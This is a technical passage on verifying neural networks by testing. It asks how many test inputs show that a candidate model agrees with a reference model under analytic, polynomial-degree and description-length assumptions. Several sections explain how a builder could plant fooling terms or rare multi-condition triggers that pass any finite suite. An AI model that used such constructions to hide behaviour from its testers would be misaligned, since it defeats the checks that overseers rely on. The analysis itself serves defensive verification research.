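as functions of the input u. Whichever two inputs a tester picks, two different members of the family agree on both. Three inputs always suffice, because two parabolas that meet at three places are identical.

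If the tester knows that h is close to f in its parameters, the number of tests needed can fall to r. Sontag proves that most parameter settings have a neighbourhood in which some set of r inputs distinguishes any two networks that compute different functions. The proof doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood, so the tester can't assume that it includes, for instance, every fine-tuned version of a model.

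*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) applies the same approach directly to feed-forward networks with analytic activations. It finds that 2q + 1 random inputs suffice, where the architecture determines q. With 2q − 2 or fewer, the suites that fail can fill a region of positive volume, so a random suite may fail. A white-box tester who can read the activations of every layer needs far fewer tests. If the activation function never takes the same value twice, as with tanh, the tester can work back from each unit's activation to the weighted sum that produced it. Each test then gives a linear equation in the unit's incoming weights and bias. One more test than the width of the widest layer is enough to solve for them, except for a set of networks with zero volume. For a network 1,000 units wide, 1,001 tests would be enough, however deep it was. GELU and SiLU take some values twice, so this second result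 doesn't cover them.

Step 2 of Sontag's proof requires analyticity. He gives a counterexample with one parameter a > 0 and inputs u > 0. The output is zero up to u = a and nonzero beyond it, and it has derivatives of every order everywhere. For any finite suite, two models whose values of a are both larger than every test output zero on the whole suite but differ on inputs between those values. So a smooth family with a single parameter may have no finite universal distinguishing set. An analytic model can imitate this threshold closely but not exactly with a steep sigmoid. Sontag also shows that 2r + 1 tests are enough for "generic" smooth families, but he considers that result fairly meaningless in applications, because a family close to the one of interest may not share its structure.

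For a model with r = 10^9 parameters, the theorem requires 2,000,000,001 tests. Unlike the count for a Lipschitz guarantee, this number doesn't depend on the input dimension. A machine running a thousand tests a second would finish in about 23 days. A model with 10^12 parameters would take 63 years on that machine, or a few weeks on a thousand such machines.

So the need for exact measurements is a bigger difficulty than the number of tests. The theorem also requires h to belong to a known family, which a black-box tester may have no way to check. For a transformer, the tests would have to be random embedding vectors, because the prompts users can type are isolated points. Sequences of different lengths also form separate spaces, so the dimension count has to be repeated for each length.

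### What a tolerance does to the theorem

The family sin(ωx) has one parameter, ω, so three random tests should be enough to determine it if outputs are compared exactly. We can check this directly with tests at x = 1, √2 and √3. Two frequencies ω and ω′ give the same output at x only if ω′ − ω is an integer multiple of 2π/x or ω′ + ω is an odd multiple of π/x. If they agree on all three tests, the same condition must hold for at least two of them. If ω and ω′ were different, the ratio of those two tests would then be rational. The ratio of any two of 1, √2 and √3 is irrational, so ω′ = ω.

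Now suppose that the tester sees only whether the output is positive or negative. Put tests at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and choose any pattern of signs. To produce it, start with the number 1, add 10^i for each test 10^(−i) that should be negative, and multiply the total by π. For the pattern plus, minus, plus, this gives ω = 101π. The outputs are then

sin(10.1π) = 0.31, sin(1.01π) = −0.03 and sin(0.101π) = 0.31.

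The method works because each added power of ten shifts the sine's angle by half a circle at its own test input, by whole circles at larger test inputs, and by very little at smaller ones. However many of these signs a tester has seen, the next one can still be positive or negative. Learning theorists say such a family "shatters" arbitrarily large sets of points.

A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. Suppose no sum of integer multiples of the test inputs is zero unless every multiplier is zero. By a theorem of Leopold Kronecker, some ω then brings the values of sin(ωx) on all the tests as close as desired to any chosen list of numbers between −1 and 1. The numbers 1, √2, √3 and √5 meet this condition. Exact outputs at the first three determine the value at √5, but with any tolerance above zero, such as 0.001, it can be almost anything between −1 and 1. Adding more tests doesn't help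 if the condition still holds. The required ω can be enormous, so limiting it would prevent this, but such a limit is also a Lipschitz constant.

Some neural networks have the same weakness as sine waves. Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proves that networks of one fixed size with the activations sine and arcsine can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy by changing only their weights. Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus had already found a single activation with this power, and *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) notes that it is analytic and S-shaped like tanh. For their networks, a fixed number of exact tests identifies the function completely. With any tolerance above zero, however, no finite suite limits how far a network can differ from f elsewhere, because a network of that size can approximate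 f on the tests and a very different function away from them.

Yarotsky also showed that most activations in practical use don't have this power, according to *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026). This rules out the most extreme behaviour for ordinary networks of a fixed size, but it doesn't by itself establish how far two such networks can differ elsewhere if they agree on the tests to within a tolerance.

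### How many digits survive outside the tests?

Numerical analysts have measured the effect of a tolerance, under stronger assumptions, on analytic continuation, which means finding an analytic function's values in one place from its values in another. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, starts with a negative result. If an analytic function g is smaller than some τ > 0 on a whole curve or disk in the complex plane, this gives no bound on g at a point that the set neither contains nor encloses, although a g that is exactly zero on the set would be zero everywhere. For any such point and any target value, some polynomial is smaller than τ on the set and takes the target value at the point.

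Trefethen obtains a bound by assuming also that |g| is at most 1 throughout a larger region. Then

|g(z)| ≤ τ^α(z),

where α(z) is between 0 and 1 and falls with distance from the known set. In terms of digits, agreement to d digits on the set guarantees α(z) · d digits at z. If g is at most 1 on a disk of radius 4 and at most τ on the disk of radius 1, then α = 1/2 at distance 2 from the centre, so sixteen digits become eight.

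The number of correct digits depends strongly on the shape of the region. In a long strip of width 2, with the function known along one end, it falls exponentially with distance from that end. At a distance of 2π it has shrunk by a factor of about 15,000, so a tester who wants three correct digits there must start with about 45,000. Trefethen also proves that, outside trivial cases, the error never shrinks in proportion to τ, which means the problem has an infinite condition number.

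Even if every test input is a real number, a function's behavior in the complex plane is relevant because it reflects how abruptly the function can change. For example, tanh(kx) becomes infinite at x = iπ/(2k). A larger weight k makes the function steeper and moves this point closer to the real line, which leaves less room around the line for a region where the function is bounded.

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, give a bound for a finite suite. They place N + 1 evenly spaced tests on the interval [−1, 1] and ask what the results imply for x slightly above 1. Applied to g = h − f, their assumptions are that |g| is at most τ on the tests, and that g is analytic and at most Q in size inside an ellipse around the interval. The ellipse has its foci at −1 and 1, and its two semi-axes add up to ρ. If there are enough tests, then

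|g(x)| ≤ C · Q/(1 − λ) · (τ/Q)^α, where λ = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ and α = −log λ / log ρ.

The factor C depends on ρ and grows only slowly as τ shrinks. The exponent α falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0 at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, where the ellipse crosses the real line and the guarantee ends.

For ρ = 3, Q = 1 and a tolerance of 10^(−6), about 630 tests are enough for the bound to hold. At x = 1.25 the exponent is 0.37, and raising the tolerance to that power gives about 0.006. Multiplying by 1/(1 − λ), which is about 3, and by C gives a bound of about 0.018C. At x = 1.67 the bound no longer gives a guarantee. Further tests don't improve the bound, and neither can any other method using the same data, because Demanet and Townsend construct a function that stays within the tolerance on all of [−1, 1] and then grows at essentially this rate. More tests would help if the discrepancies were independent random errors,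 since these average out, but a candidate fitted to the suite needn't produce such errors.

The guarantee can extend almost to x = 1.86 for tanh(x), but only to about x = 1.012 for tanh(10x). An analytic network with large weights can therefore satisfy all the assumptions and still allow almost no extrapolation.

These bounds are for a single variable, and analyticity doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality. Novak and Woźniakowski's fooling functions are polynomials, so they are analytic. Sontag's theorem doesn't contradict their result, because their family of polynomials has 2^⌊d/2⌋ coefficients and the number of tests in his theorem grows with the number of parameters.

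### Distinct prompts have distinct hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues apply the identity theorem to the parameters of a transformer instead of its inputs. They fix two different prompts and compare their last-token hidden states, the vectors from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. The squared distance between these vectors is an analytic function of the parameters, so it is zero either for every parameter setting or only on a set of settings with zero volume.

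One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to exclude the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through to the end. If they differ earlier, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. There are finitely many prompts up to a maximum length, so the exceptional settings for all pairs together still have zero volume. A model with random initial weights, drawn from any distribution with a density, therefore gives every prompt a different hidden state with probability 1.

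Nikolaou and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent almost surely doesn't move the parameters into the exceptional set in any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each step is an analytic map of the parameters that can't flatten a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. Someone can still put the parameters in the exceptional set by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

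They also looked for collisions in trained models, counting two hidden states as colliding if they were less than 10^(−6) apart. They found none in about five billion comparisons per model among 100,000 prompts from four datasets. The smallest distance in the final layer was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and larger for the three other models in the same comparison. In a harder test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest hidden states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collision. These samples are still a tiny share of all possible prompts.

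The proof treats parameters as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) examines the effect of rounding hidden states. If the closest two states on a set of prompts are a distance M apart and each has d coordinates, rounding every coordinate to a grid with spacing below M/√d can't merge any of them. In experiments on Llama-3 and Qwen models, rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits caused a small number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead and found no collisions.

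Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. It reconstructs the text one token at a time, trying candidates until the state matches. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all of 100 prompts exactly, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from hidden states to output distributions, under which two different prompts almost never give the same next-token probabilities in exact arithmetic.

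The hidden state therefore distinguishes each test prompt from every other prompt, and a builder can use this to make a fooling function. If s₁, …, s_N are the hidden states of the test prompts, the term c · |s − s₁|² ⋯ |s − s_N|² is zero on every test and nonzero for any other prompt with state s. Adding it to one of the outputs gives a candidate model that passes the suite exactly and can differ from f by any amount on an untested prompt. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce such a term, and separating states that lie close together may require large weights. But analyticity does not prevent a transformer from treating the test prompts differently from all others.

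## How many tests does a bound on polynomial degree require?

The term |x − x₁|² ⋯ |x − x_N|², which lets a builder pass any N tests with an analytic model, is a polynomial of degree 2N, so a limit on degree rules it out once 2N exceeds that limit. Other polynomials of lower degree may still be zero at every test point, so the tester needs to know how many tests rule them all out.

The degree d of a polynomial in n input variables is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, counting repeats, so x₁²x₂ + x₃ has degree 3. If f and h both have degree at most d, so does g = h − f, because subtraction can't create terms of higher degree. Only the degree of g matters, so the reference model f can be far more complicated, as long as h differs from it by a polynomial of low degree.

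### Suites that determine a polynomial

A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros, so if g is zero on d + 1 different tests, it is zero everywhere, whichever inputs the tester chose.

With several variables, the minimum number of tests is the number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree at most d in n variables has C(n + d, d) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. For n = 10 and d = 3, this is 286. Each test on which g is zero gives one linear equation in the coefficients. With 285 tests, as with the extra tanh units, these equations have a nonzero solution, which can be scaled to give a fooling function of any size. If there are 286 tests and their equations are independent, the only solution is zero.

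Brudnyi and Yomdin (2013), in *Norming Sets and Related Remez-type Inequalities*, express this condition as the requirement that a determinant is not zero. Equivalently, no nonzero polynomial of degree d vanishes at every test in the suite. The determinant is a polynomial in the coordinates of the tests, so tests drawn at random from a distribution with a density meet the condition with probability 1.

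For n = 768, the length of an embedding in GPT-2 Small, about 76 million tests determine a polynomial of degree 3. A machine running a thousand tests a second would finish in 21 hours, and the result would hold even if the builder of h had read the suite. Lipschitz models with as many coordinates require at least 2^768 tests to do better than a single test. But the number of tests for polynomials rises steeply with the degree, reaching about 2 × 10^22 at d = 10.

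Hand-picked tests can fail the condition, as tests on a circle do for degree 2. But a well-placed suite doesn't have to spread over the input space. With two variables and d = 2, for example, the tests can all lie on the curve x₂ = x₁³. On this curve, the six possible terms 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² become 1, x₁, x₁³, x₁², x₁⁴ and x₁⁶. These are all different powers of x₁, so g becomes a polynomial of degree at most 6 in x₁ with the same six coefficients. If g is zero at seven different tests on the curve, all six coefficients must be zero. Brudnyi and Yomdin give similar curves for any degree and any number of variables.

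A tester who can't choose the inputs can use the spacing condition instead. For a square of side 1, Yomdin requires more than (2d − 1)² + 8d/ρ tests, with every two at least ρ apart in at least one coordinate. For d = 3 and ρ = 0.01, the tester needs 2,426 tests, although ten would be enough if the tester could choose where to place them.

### How far a tolerance can grow

For degree 10 on the interval [−1, 1], eleven tests are enough if the models agree exactly on them. If they agree only within a tolerance, their difference can grow elsewhere in the domain by up to a factor R, the suite's Remez constant. For evenly spaced tests, Yomdin's bound on R is 244 with 101 tests, 3.4 with 1,001 and 1.2 with 10,001. Tests that would be redundant under exact agreement therefore tighten the limit on how far the models can differ.

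No number of tests inside the interval usefully limits how far two models can differ far outside it. The Chebyshev polynomial T_d, which equals cos(d · arccos x) on [−1, 1], stays between −1 and 1 there. By a classical inequality of Chebyshev, no other polynomial of degree d with this property is larger in absolute value at any point outside the interval. The difference g(x) = 0.001 · T₁₀(x) is within a tolerance of 0.001 throughout [−1, 1] but reaches 7.6 at x = 1.5 and 262 at x = 2. If the degree limit were 20, the difference at x = 2 could be 137 million. A degree limit does give a finite bound at every x, whereas the bound for analytic functions stops at the edge of an ellipse. To rely on the degree bound, however, a tester has to test across the whole range of inputs that matter.

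When there are many variables, two models that agree only to within a tolerance on the tests can differ by much more elsewhere, even inside the tested range. Becker, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Dimension-free discretizations of the uniform norm by small product sets*, study product grids, which take K values for each variable and include every combination. They prove that if g has total degree at most d and degree at most K − 1 in each variable, then R is at most C^d, where C depends on K and on the spacing of the values but not on n. The bound in Yomdin's earlier inequality does depend on n, as *A dimension-free discrete Remez-type inequality on the polytorus* (2023) points out. For K = 2 on the cube [−1, 1]^n, testing all the corners gives R = 1, because a polynomial that is linear in each variable separately has its largest absolute value at a corner.

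However, a product grid has K^n tests. Becker and colleagues show that a much smaller part of the grid can be enough, but they also prove that keeping R below a fixed limit requires a suite that grows exponentially with n, even for d = 1. To see why, let g be the sum of 768 variables, each with a plus or minus sign, on the cube [−1, 1]^768. At the corner that matches the signs, g equals 768. If the signs are chosen at random, the terms mostly cancel on any one test, and the chance that |g| reaches 384 there is below 2e^(−96). So unless the suite has more than 10^41 tests, some choice of signs keeps |g| below 384 on every test, which makes R greater than 2. With exact agreement, 769 tests would have been enough to determine g.

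A tester who accepts a larger R can use far fewer tests. In *Sampling discretization of the uniform norm and applications*, Kosov and Temlyakov (2023) consider any family of continuous functions that are weighted sums of M fixed ones, as polynomials are. For any such family, some suite of 9^M tests brings R down to 2. They also report that some suite of 2M tests keeps R below a constant times √M, though the theorem establishes only that such a suite exists. For cubic polynomials in 768 variables, √M is about 8,700, so a tolerance of one in a million on the tests would grow to at most about 0.009 times that constant elsewhere.

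### Binary inputs

If every input is a list of n zeros and ones, powers are redundant because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Each term of a polynomial is then a coefficient times a product of different entries, and the degree is the interaction order, the largest number of entries that one term combines. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (Filmus, 2025) starts from the fact that every function on such lists can be written as a polynomial of this kind in exactly one way. Assuming that the degree is at most d therefore restricts the function only if d is smaller than n.

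When d is small, two models can't disagree only rarely. According to *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (2024), two different polynomials of degree d disagree on at least a 2^(−d) share of all inputs. The proof separates one variable from the rest. Write

g = x_n · a + b,

where a and b don't contain x_n, so that a has degree at most d − 1. If a is zero for every input, g doesn't depend on x_n, and the argument can start again with one variable fewer. Otherwise, assume that the result already holds for fewer variables. Then a is nonzero on at least a 2^(−(d−1)) share of the settings of the other variables. For each of those settings, g is b when x_n = 0 and a + b when x_n = 1. The two values differ, so at least one isn't zero. That leaves at least half of the share, which is 2^(−d).

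Suppose f and h are fixed before the tester draws N inputs uniformly at random. If they differ at all, they agree on every test with probability at most (1 − 2^(−d))^N. For d = 10, about 4,700 tests bring this probability below 1%, whether the models have 20 input variables or 20,000. Two different models within the degree limit must differ on at least 2^(−10), or about 0.1%, of inputs, so agreement on all these tests shows with 99% confidence that the models are identical. Without the degree limit, it would show with the same confidence only that they differ on less than about 0.1% of inputs. The number of tests needed rises to about 4.8 million for d = 20 and 4.9 billion for d = 30.

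A trigger with d conditions shows that the share can't be larger. Let h differ from f only when ten particular switches are all on. Then g is a multiple of x₁x₂ ⋯ x₁₀, which has degree 10 and is nonzero on exactly one input in 1,024. A trigger that requires all n inputs to match a secret pattern has degree n. So on binary inputs, a degree limit excludes triggers with many conditions, and random tests find those with few. The test inputs must be drawn uniformly, though. If each switch is independently on in only 1% of the tester's data, all ten are on in one input in 10^20.

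Those 4,700 tests don't protect against a builder who has seen them, but a fixed suite of all inputs with at most d ones does. The all-zeros input gives the constant term of g, each input with a single one then gives the coefficient of one variable, each input with two ones gives the coefficient of one pair, and so on. For n = 20 and d = 2, the suite has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 tests, one per coefficient, so no smaller suite can work. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, it has about 2.7 × 10^23 tests.

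A tolerance weakens this suite too. In the example with 211 tests, let g be +τ on the all-zeros input, −τ on inputs with a single one and +τ on inputs with two. Each variable then has the coefficient −2τ and each pair has 4τ, so g equals 721τ on the all-ones input. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore allows a difference of 0.72 on that input.

If an average guarantee is enough, a tester can reconstruct an unknown low-degree model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (Zhang, 2024) describes an algorithm by Linial, Mansour and Nisan that estimates every coefficient from on the order of n^d · log n random samples. In 2022, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili reduced this to the order of log n, for a fixed degree and a fixed mean squared error, by discarding coefficients with small estimates. The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality limits how much the discarded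 coefficients can add up to.

Zhang also mentions a result that makes low degree implausible for many classifiers. A function with binary inputs, two possible outputs and degree at most d depends on no more than a constant times 2^d of its inputs. A degree-3 spam filter whose inputs record whether each of 10,000 words is present would therefore have to ignore nearly all of them. Trained transformers tend towards functions whose output seldom changes when one input symbol changes, but this tendency does not set an upper limit on d.

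### Larger alphabets

Many inputs are sequences of symbols from an alphabet of size V > 2. A function of such a sequence has interaction order k if it is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k positions. If we number the symbols from 1 to V, any function of a single symbol is a polynomial of degree at most V − 1 in that symbol's number, so a function of interaction order k has degree at most k(V − 1).

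*A Near-Optimal Polynomial Distance Lemma Over Boolean Slices* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2025) states the general form of the Ore–DeMillo–Lipton–Schwartz–Zippel lemma. If each variable takes V values, a nonzero polynomial of degree d is nonzero on at least a V^(−d/(V−1)) fraction of inputs. When d = k(V − 1), this bound is V^(−k), which is exactly the fraction of inputs that activate a trigger requiring k particular symbols in k particular positions.

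For V = 100,000, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, and k = 3, the share is one in 10^15. Finding a difference with 99% probability could take 4.6 × 10^15 uniform random tests, or about 146,000 years at a thousand tests a second, so even a trigger with three conditions is too rare for random tests to find. For k = 2 it could take 46 billion tests, and for k = 1 about 460,000.

The same lemma also guarantees that g is nonzero on at least a 1 − d/V share of inputs, which is a much better bound when the degree d is small compared with V. If each variable is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 and g has degree 10, a random test misses the difference with probability at most 1 in 100,000. This helps with quantities such as prices and distances, on which an output may depend smoothly. But the numbers assigned to tokens are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a model's output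 to be a low-degree polynomial in them.

### Low degree in software testing

Algebraic program testing, like the testing of finite state machines, starts from a class assumed to contain both the program and a correct version of it. In *A probabilistic remark on algebraic program testing*, DeMillo and Lipton (1978) pointed out to software engineers that if the programs in the class compute polynomials, a few random inputs are enough to test the program.

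Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, recalls that the main point of his paper with DeMillo was to get by with far fewer than (d + 1)^n evaluations. A polynomial in n variables, each with degree at most d, can have that many coefficients, which is about a million for d = 3 and n = 10. Lipton gives the paper's bound on the chance that a random test misses a difference as dn/|S|, where |S| is the number of values from which the tester draws each variable. With a million values and the same d and n, the chance is at most 30 in a million. DeMillo and Lipton didn't state the result as a lemma because they thought engineers would skip a formal paper, and others later received most of the credit.

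The guarantee holds only if the arithmetic is exact and the program computes a polynomial within the degree bound. If someone adds a line that returns zero when the first input is 4,217, the program no longer meets the second condition, and a random test that draws that input from a million possible values would almost certainly miss the change.

Engineers use a different low-order assumption for programs with menus, flags and categories. In t-way combinatorial testing, the tester lists the settings that can vary, called factors, and their possible values. A tool then builds a covering array, a table of tests that includes, for any t factors, every combination of their values at least once. If a fault appears whenever some combination of at most t values is present, the array will expose it.

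In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each. It has 10^20 possible settings and more than 48 million combinations of four values. Each test contains 4,845 of those combinations, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 tests, and about 20,000 should be enough in practice. One tool covered all pairs of values with 180 tests.

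Their evidence for the assumption comes from failure records:

| Software | Records | Conditions needed to cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | 109 recalls | 97% needed at most two; the most complex needed four |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Bug-tracking databases | More than 70% needed one or two; none needed more than six |
| Planning software on a NASA spacecraft | Bugs sorted by type | Pairs exposed over 80% of some types but only about half of others |

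Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a NASA data system, and in all the software they reviewed, no failure took more than four to six conditions to trigger. The US standards agency NIST, where Kuhn works, has since extended the finding to thousands of failure reports, according to its *Our Research Program*. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but adds that such testing can't guarantee finding every defect.

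This is good evidence about accidental faults in conventional software, but the records contain only failures that somebody noticed. A fault that needs ten rare conditions at once would seldom enter a bug database. Only 109 of the 342 device recalls included enough detail to count the conditions. Someone who plants a trigger can make it depend on as many conditions as they like. Kuhn and colleagues caution that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and that variables with many values must be grouped into classes of values that the tester assumes are equivalent.

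A covering array also proves less than a limit on interaction order might suggest. With three binary factors, the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 contain every combination of two values. Yet the function

g = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

has degree 2, is zero on all four tests, and equals 1 at 100 and −3 at 111. The array exposes any fault that a pair of values always causes, but contributions from several pairs can cancel. Excluding every difference of degree 2 takes seven tests, one for each coefficient.

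Researchers have adapted combinatorial testing to neural networks, mostly by choosing new kinds of factor. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes three such methods. DeepCT covers combinations of neuron activations. LV-CIT covers combinations of labels, for classifiers that assign several labels to an image. CIT4DNN uses a second network to represent each image by a few numbers, then divides each number's range into equally likely regions and covers combinations of regions. *TestifAI* (2026) considers combinations of input perturbations at different severities, and notes that earlier methods aim for diverse tests and don't predict how perturbations interact. *M³-Test* (2026) cites an evaluation in which raising neuron coverage didn't reliably help to find defects.

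*M³-Test*, which tests models that answer questions about images, also shows that the guarantee depends on how the tester defines the factors. Suppose a tester has five types of image change and five types of text change, each at four levels of strength. If the 20 image variants form one factor and the 20 text variants another, covering all pairs takes 400 tests. If type and level are separate factors, 25 tests can cover all pairs, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when one type of image change, at one level, is combined with one type of text change. Neither set of tests covers a trigger that depends on something the tester didn't list as a factor, such as a particular word in the question.

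## Does a limit on description length make a finite test suite sufficient?

If the tester limits description length, they don't have to list in advance the factors a trigger might depend on. The description length of a function is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that computes it. A neural network's weights plus a short program that runs the network are one description of it, so their combined size is an upper limit on its description length. Switching to another language changes the description length by at most the length of a translator between the two languages.

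If the tester knows that h has a description of at most B bits, then h is one of at most 2^(B+1) − 1 functions, because there are that many bit strings of length B or less. So there is a finite suite that contains, for each of these functions that differs from f, an input on which it differs. If h agrees with f on the whole suite, it equals f everywhere.

Allowing a tolerance τ weakens the guarantee less here than it does for analytic functions or polynomials. For each function in the class that differs from f by more than τ somewhere, the suite can include one input where it does. Any h in the class that stays within τ of f on this suite then stays within τ of f everywhere.

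The argument shows only that such a suite exists and has fewer than 2^(B+1) tests, which for B = 1,000 is about 10^301. It does not show how many tests are necessary or how to find them.

### The cost of a single exception

For any prompt z, let h be a program that outputs something wrong on z and otherwise runs f. It consists of f's program, a line of extra code and a copy of z. If we number all N possible prompts, we can store z as its number, which takes about log₂ N bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 16.6 bits, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 16,600 bits. About 1,040 parameters of 16 bits can hold that much information, which is about a millionth of the parameters in a model with a billion of them.

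If B exceeds f's description length by 16,600 bits plus a constant for the extra line, the class contains a program of this kind for every prompt. Each one differs from f on a single prompt, and only a test on that prompt can reveal the difference. A sufficient suite must therefore include all 10^5000 prompts, just as it would without the limit.

Setting B closer to f's description length reduces the number of tests required, but that number can still be large. If k bits remain after the extra line, a program can use them to specify any of the first 2^k prompts in the numbered list, so the suite must include all of those prompts. Thirty spare bits require about a billion tests, and each further bit doubles the number.

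Ordinary text takes fewer than 16.6 bits per token to encode. If f is a language model, h already contains it and can use its predictions to compress z. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical training loss at about 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token. A model with that loss can encode typical text at the same rate, so an exception for 1,000 tokens of such text takes about 2,900 bits, or 180 parameters. A condition that covers many prompts at once, such as a check on the date, can take far fewer bits.

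The tester would have to know f's description length to keep the margin small, but no algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary function. The size of the weights is an upper limit, but it can be much too high. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compress a model by recording how it was taught. At each training step, the model (the student) generates candidate training texts from a known random seed. A teacher model picks one, and the code records only which one. Anyone with the code can repeat the training and obtain the same student.

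For language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes roughly one bit per parameter. Suppose f is such a student, with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. If the tester sets B to the size of the stored weights, about 15 billion bits are left over, enough to encode some 900,000 exceptions of 1,000 arbitrary tokens each.

### How long do the tests have to be?

If inputs can have any length, the suite may have to contain very long ones. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study how long, using a learner that is given the output of a function from a known class on every binary string up to some length and must then get all longer strings right. If two functions in the class agree on all the given strings, the learner can't determine which is correct, so the strings must be long enough to separate every two functions in the class. Chen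 and colleagues prove that this length is also sufficient for a learner that always picks the simplest function consistent with the data. If h and f are both in the class, a tester who compares them on all strings up to that length will also find any difference.

The simplest case is the finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects a string depending on the state it ends in. If two automata each have at most n states, comparing them on all strings of length up to 2n − 2 is enough to determine whether they agree on every string.

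The standard argument groups the states of both automata, at most 2n in all, so that two states share a group if no string of at most k symbols is accepted from one and rejected from the other. For k = 0 there are at most two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. Increasing k by one either splits a group or changes nothing, and once an increase changes nothing, no later increase does. Since 2n states can form at most 2n groups, the splitting must end by k = 2n − 2.

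For n = 10, the tester needs all strings of up to 18 symbols. A binary alphabet gives 524,287 of them, which take about nine minutes at a thousand tests a second. An alphabet of 100,000 symbols gives about 10^90. A tester who knows f needs far fewer, because the suites that Vaandrager and Melse describe grow exponentially only with the number of states h may have beyond those of f. These suites must still try every symbol in every state, which means a million transitions for ten states and 100,000 symbols.

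Chen and colleagues also prove bounds for two classes of program related to transformers. Both belong to C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, which can express every function that a transformer with finite precision can compute. A program in the one-layer class outputs 1 when

a · (number of ones) − b · (length of the string) − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in absolute value. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, for example, the program checks whether more than half of the symbols are ones. Strings of length on the order of T² are enough to separate any two such programs. They have to be that long because the constant d can mask the difference between two nearly equal ratios b/a until the counts are large.

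The output depends only on the string's length and its number of ones, so testing one string for each combination up to that length is enough. Up to length 100, that makes about 5,000 tests instead of more than 10^30.

Programs in the two-layer class have K "heads". Each head marks the positions where the share of ones so far exceeds that head's threshold, and the program compares a weighted sum of the marks with a final threshold. The sufficient length for this class is T^(O(K)), which is polynomial in T for a fixed K but grows exponentially with K. Chen and colleagues have no matching lower bound, though they suspect that lengths at least on the order of T^K are necessary when K is at most about log T. Both classes are much simpler than a full transformer.

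### Why nobody can calculate the suite for general programs

Programmers use context-free grammars to define the syntax of programming languages. There are finitely many grammars up to any given size, so testing all strings up to some finite length is enough to distinguish any two that define different languages. But Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute such a length from the size.

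Their proof links the length to the equivalence problem, the problem of deciding whether two given descriptions compute the same function. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length for grammars, it would be possible to decide whether two grammars are equivalent by calculating the length for the larger one and comparing the two on every string up to that length. But Baker and Book showed in 1974 that no algorithm can decide equivalence even for a restricted kind of context-free grammar.

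Conversely, if an algorithm can decide equivalence for some class, a tester can compute a sufficient test length for any size limit. The tester lists all the descriptions within the limit and uses the algorithm to find the pairs that aren't equivalent. For each of these pairs, the tester tries strings in order of length until one separates them, which must happen eventually. The length of the longest string found is sufficient.

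General programs have the same problem, even if the tester admits only programs that finish on every input. Let f output 0 for every whole number t. For any program P, let h run P for t steps, then output 1 if P has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. This h always finishes, is only a constant number of bits longer than P, and differs from f if and only if P eventually stops. If an algorithm could turn a limit of B bits into a sufficient suite, a tester could therefore run h on that suite to find out whether any given P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

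The suite also needs very large inputs. The rules of a Turing machine with five states and two symbols fit in about 44 bits. The slowest machine of this size that stops takes 47,176,870 steps, so the h built from it matches f on every input below that number. The largest input the suite needs grows faster than any computable function of B.

Capping the length of the input removes this obstacle. There are finitely many prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, and testing all of them is sufficient. But if the limit on description length allows one arbitrary exception, no smaller suite is sufficient.

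### The Occam bound for random tests

A limit on description length is much more useful to a tester who only wants to bound how often h and f disagree. Suppose the tester fixes the class first and then draws N random tests from a distribution D. Any particular h that disagrees with f on more than a share ε of inputs passes all N tests with probability below (1 − ε)^N. There are fewer than 2^(B+1) functions in the class, so the chance that even one of the functions with such a high disagreement rate passes is below

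2^(B+1) · (1 − ε)^N.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents this argument as close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Since (1 − ε)^N is at most e^(−εN), the chance is at most 5% when

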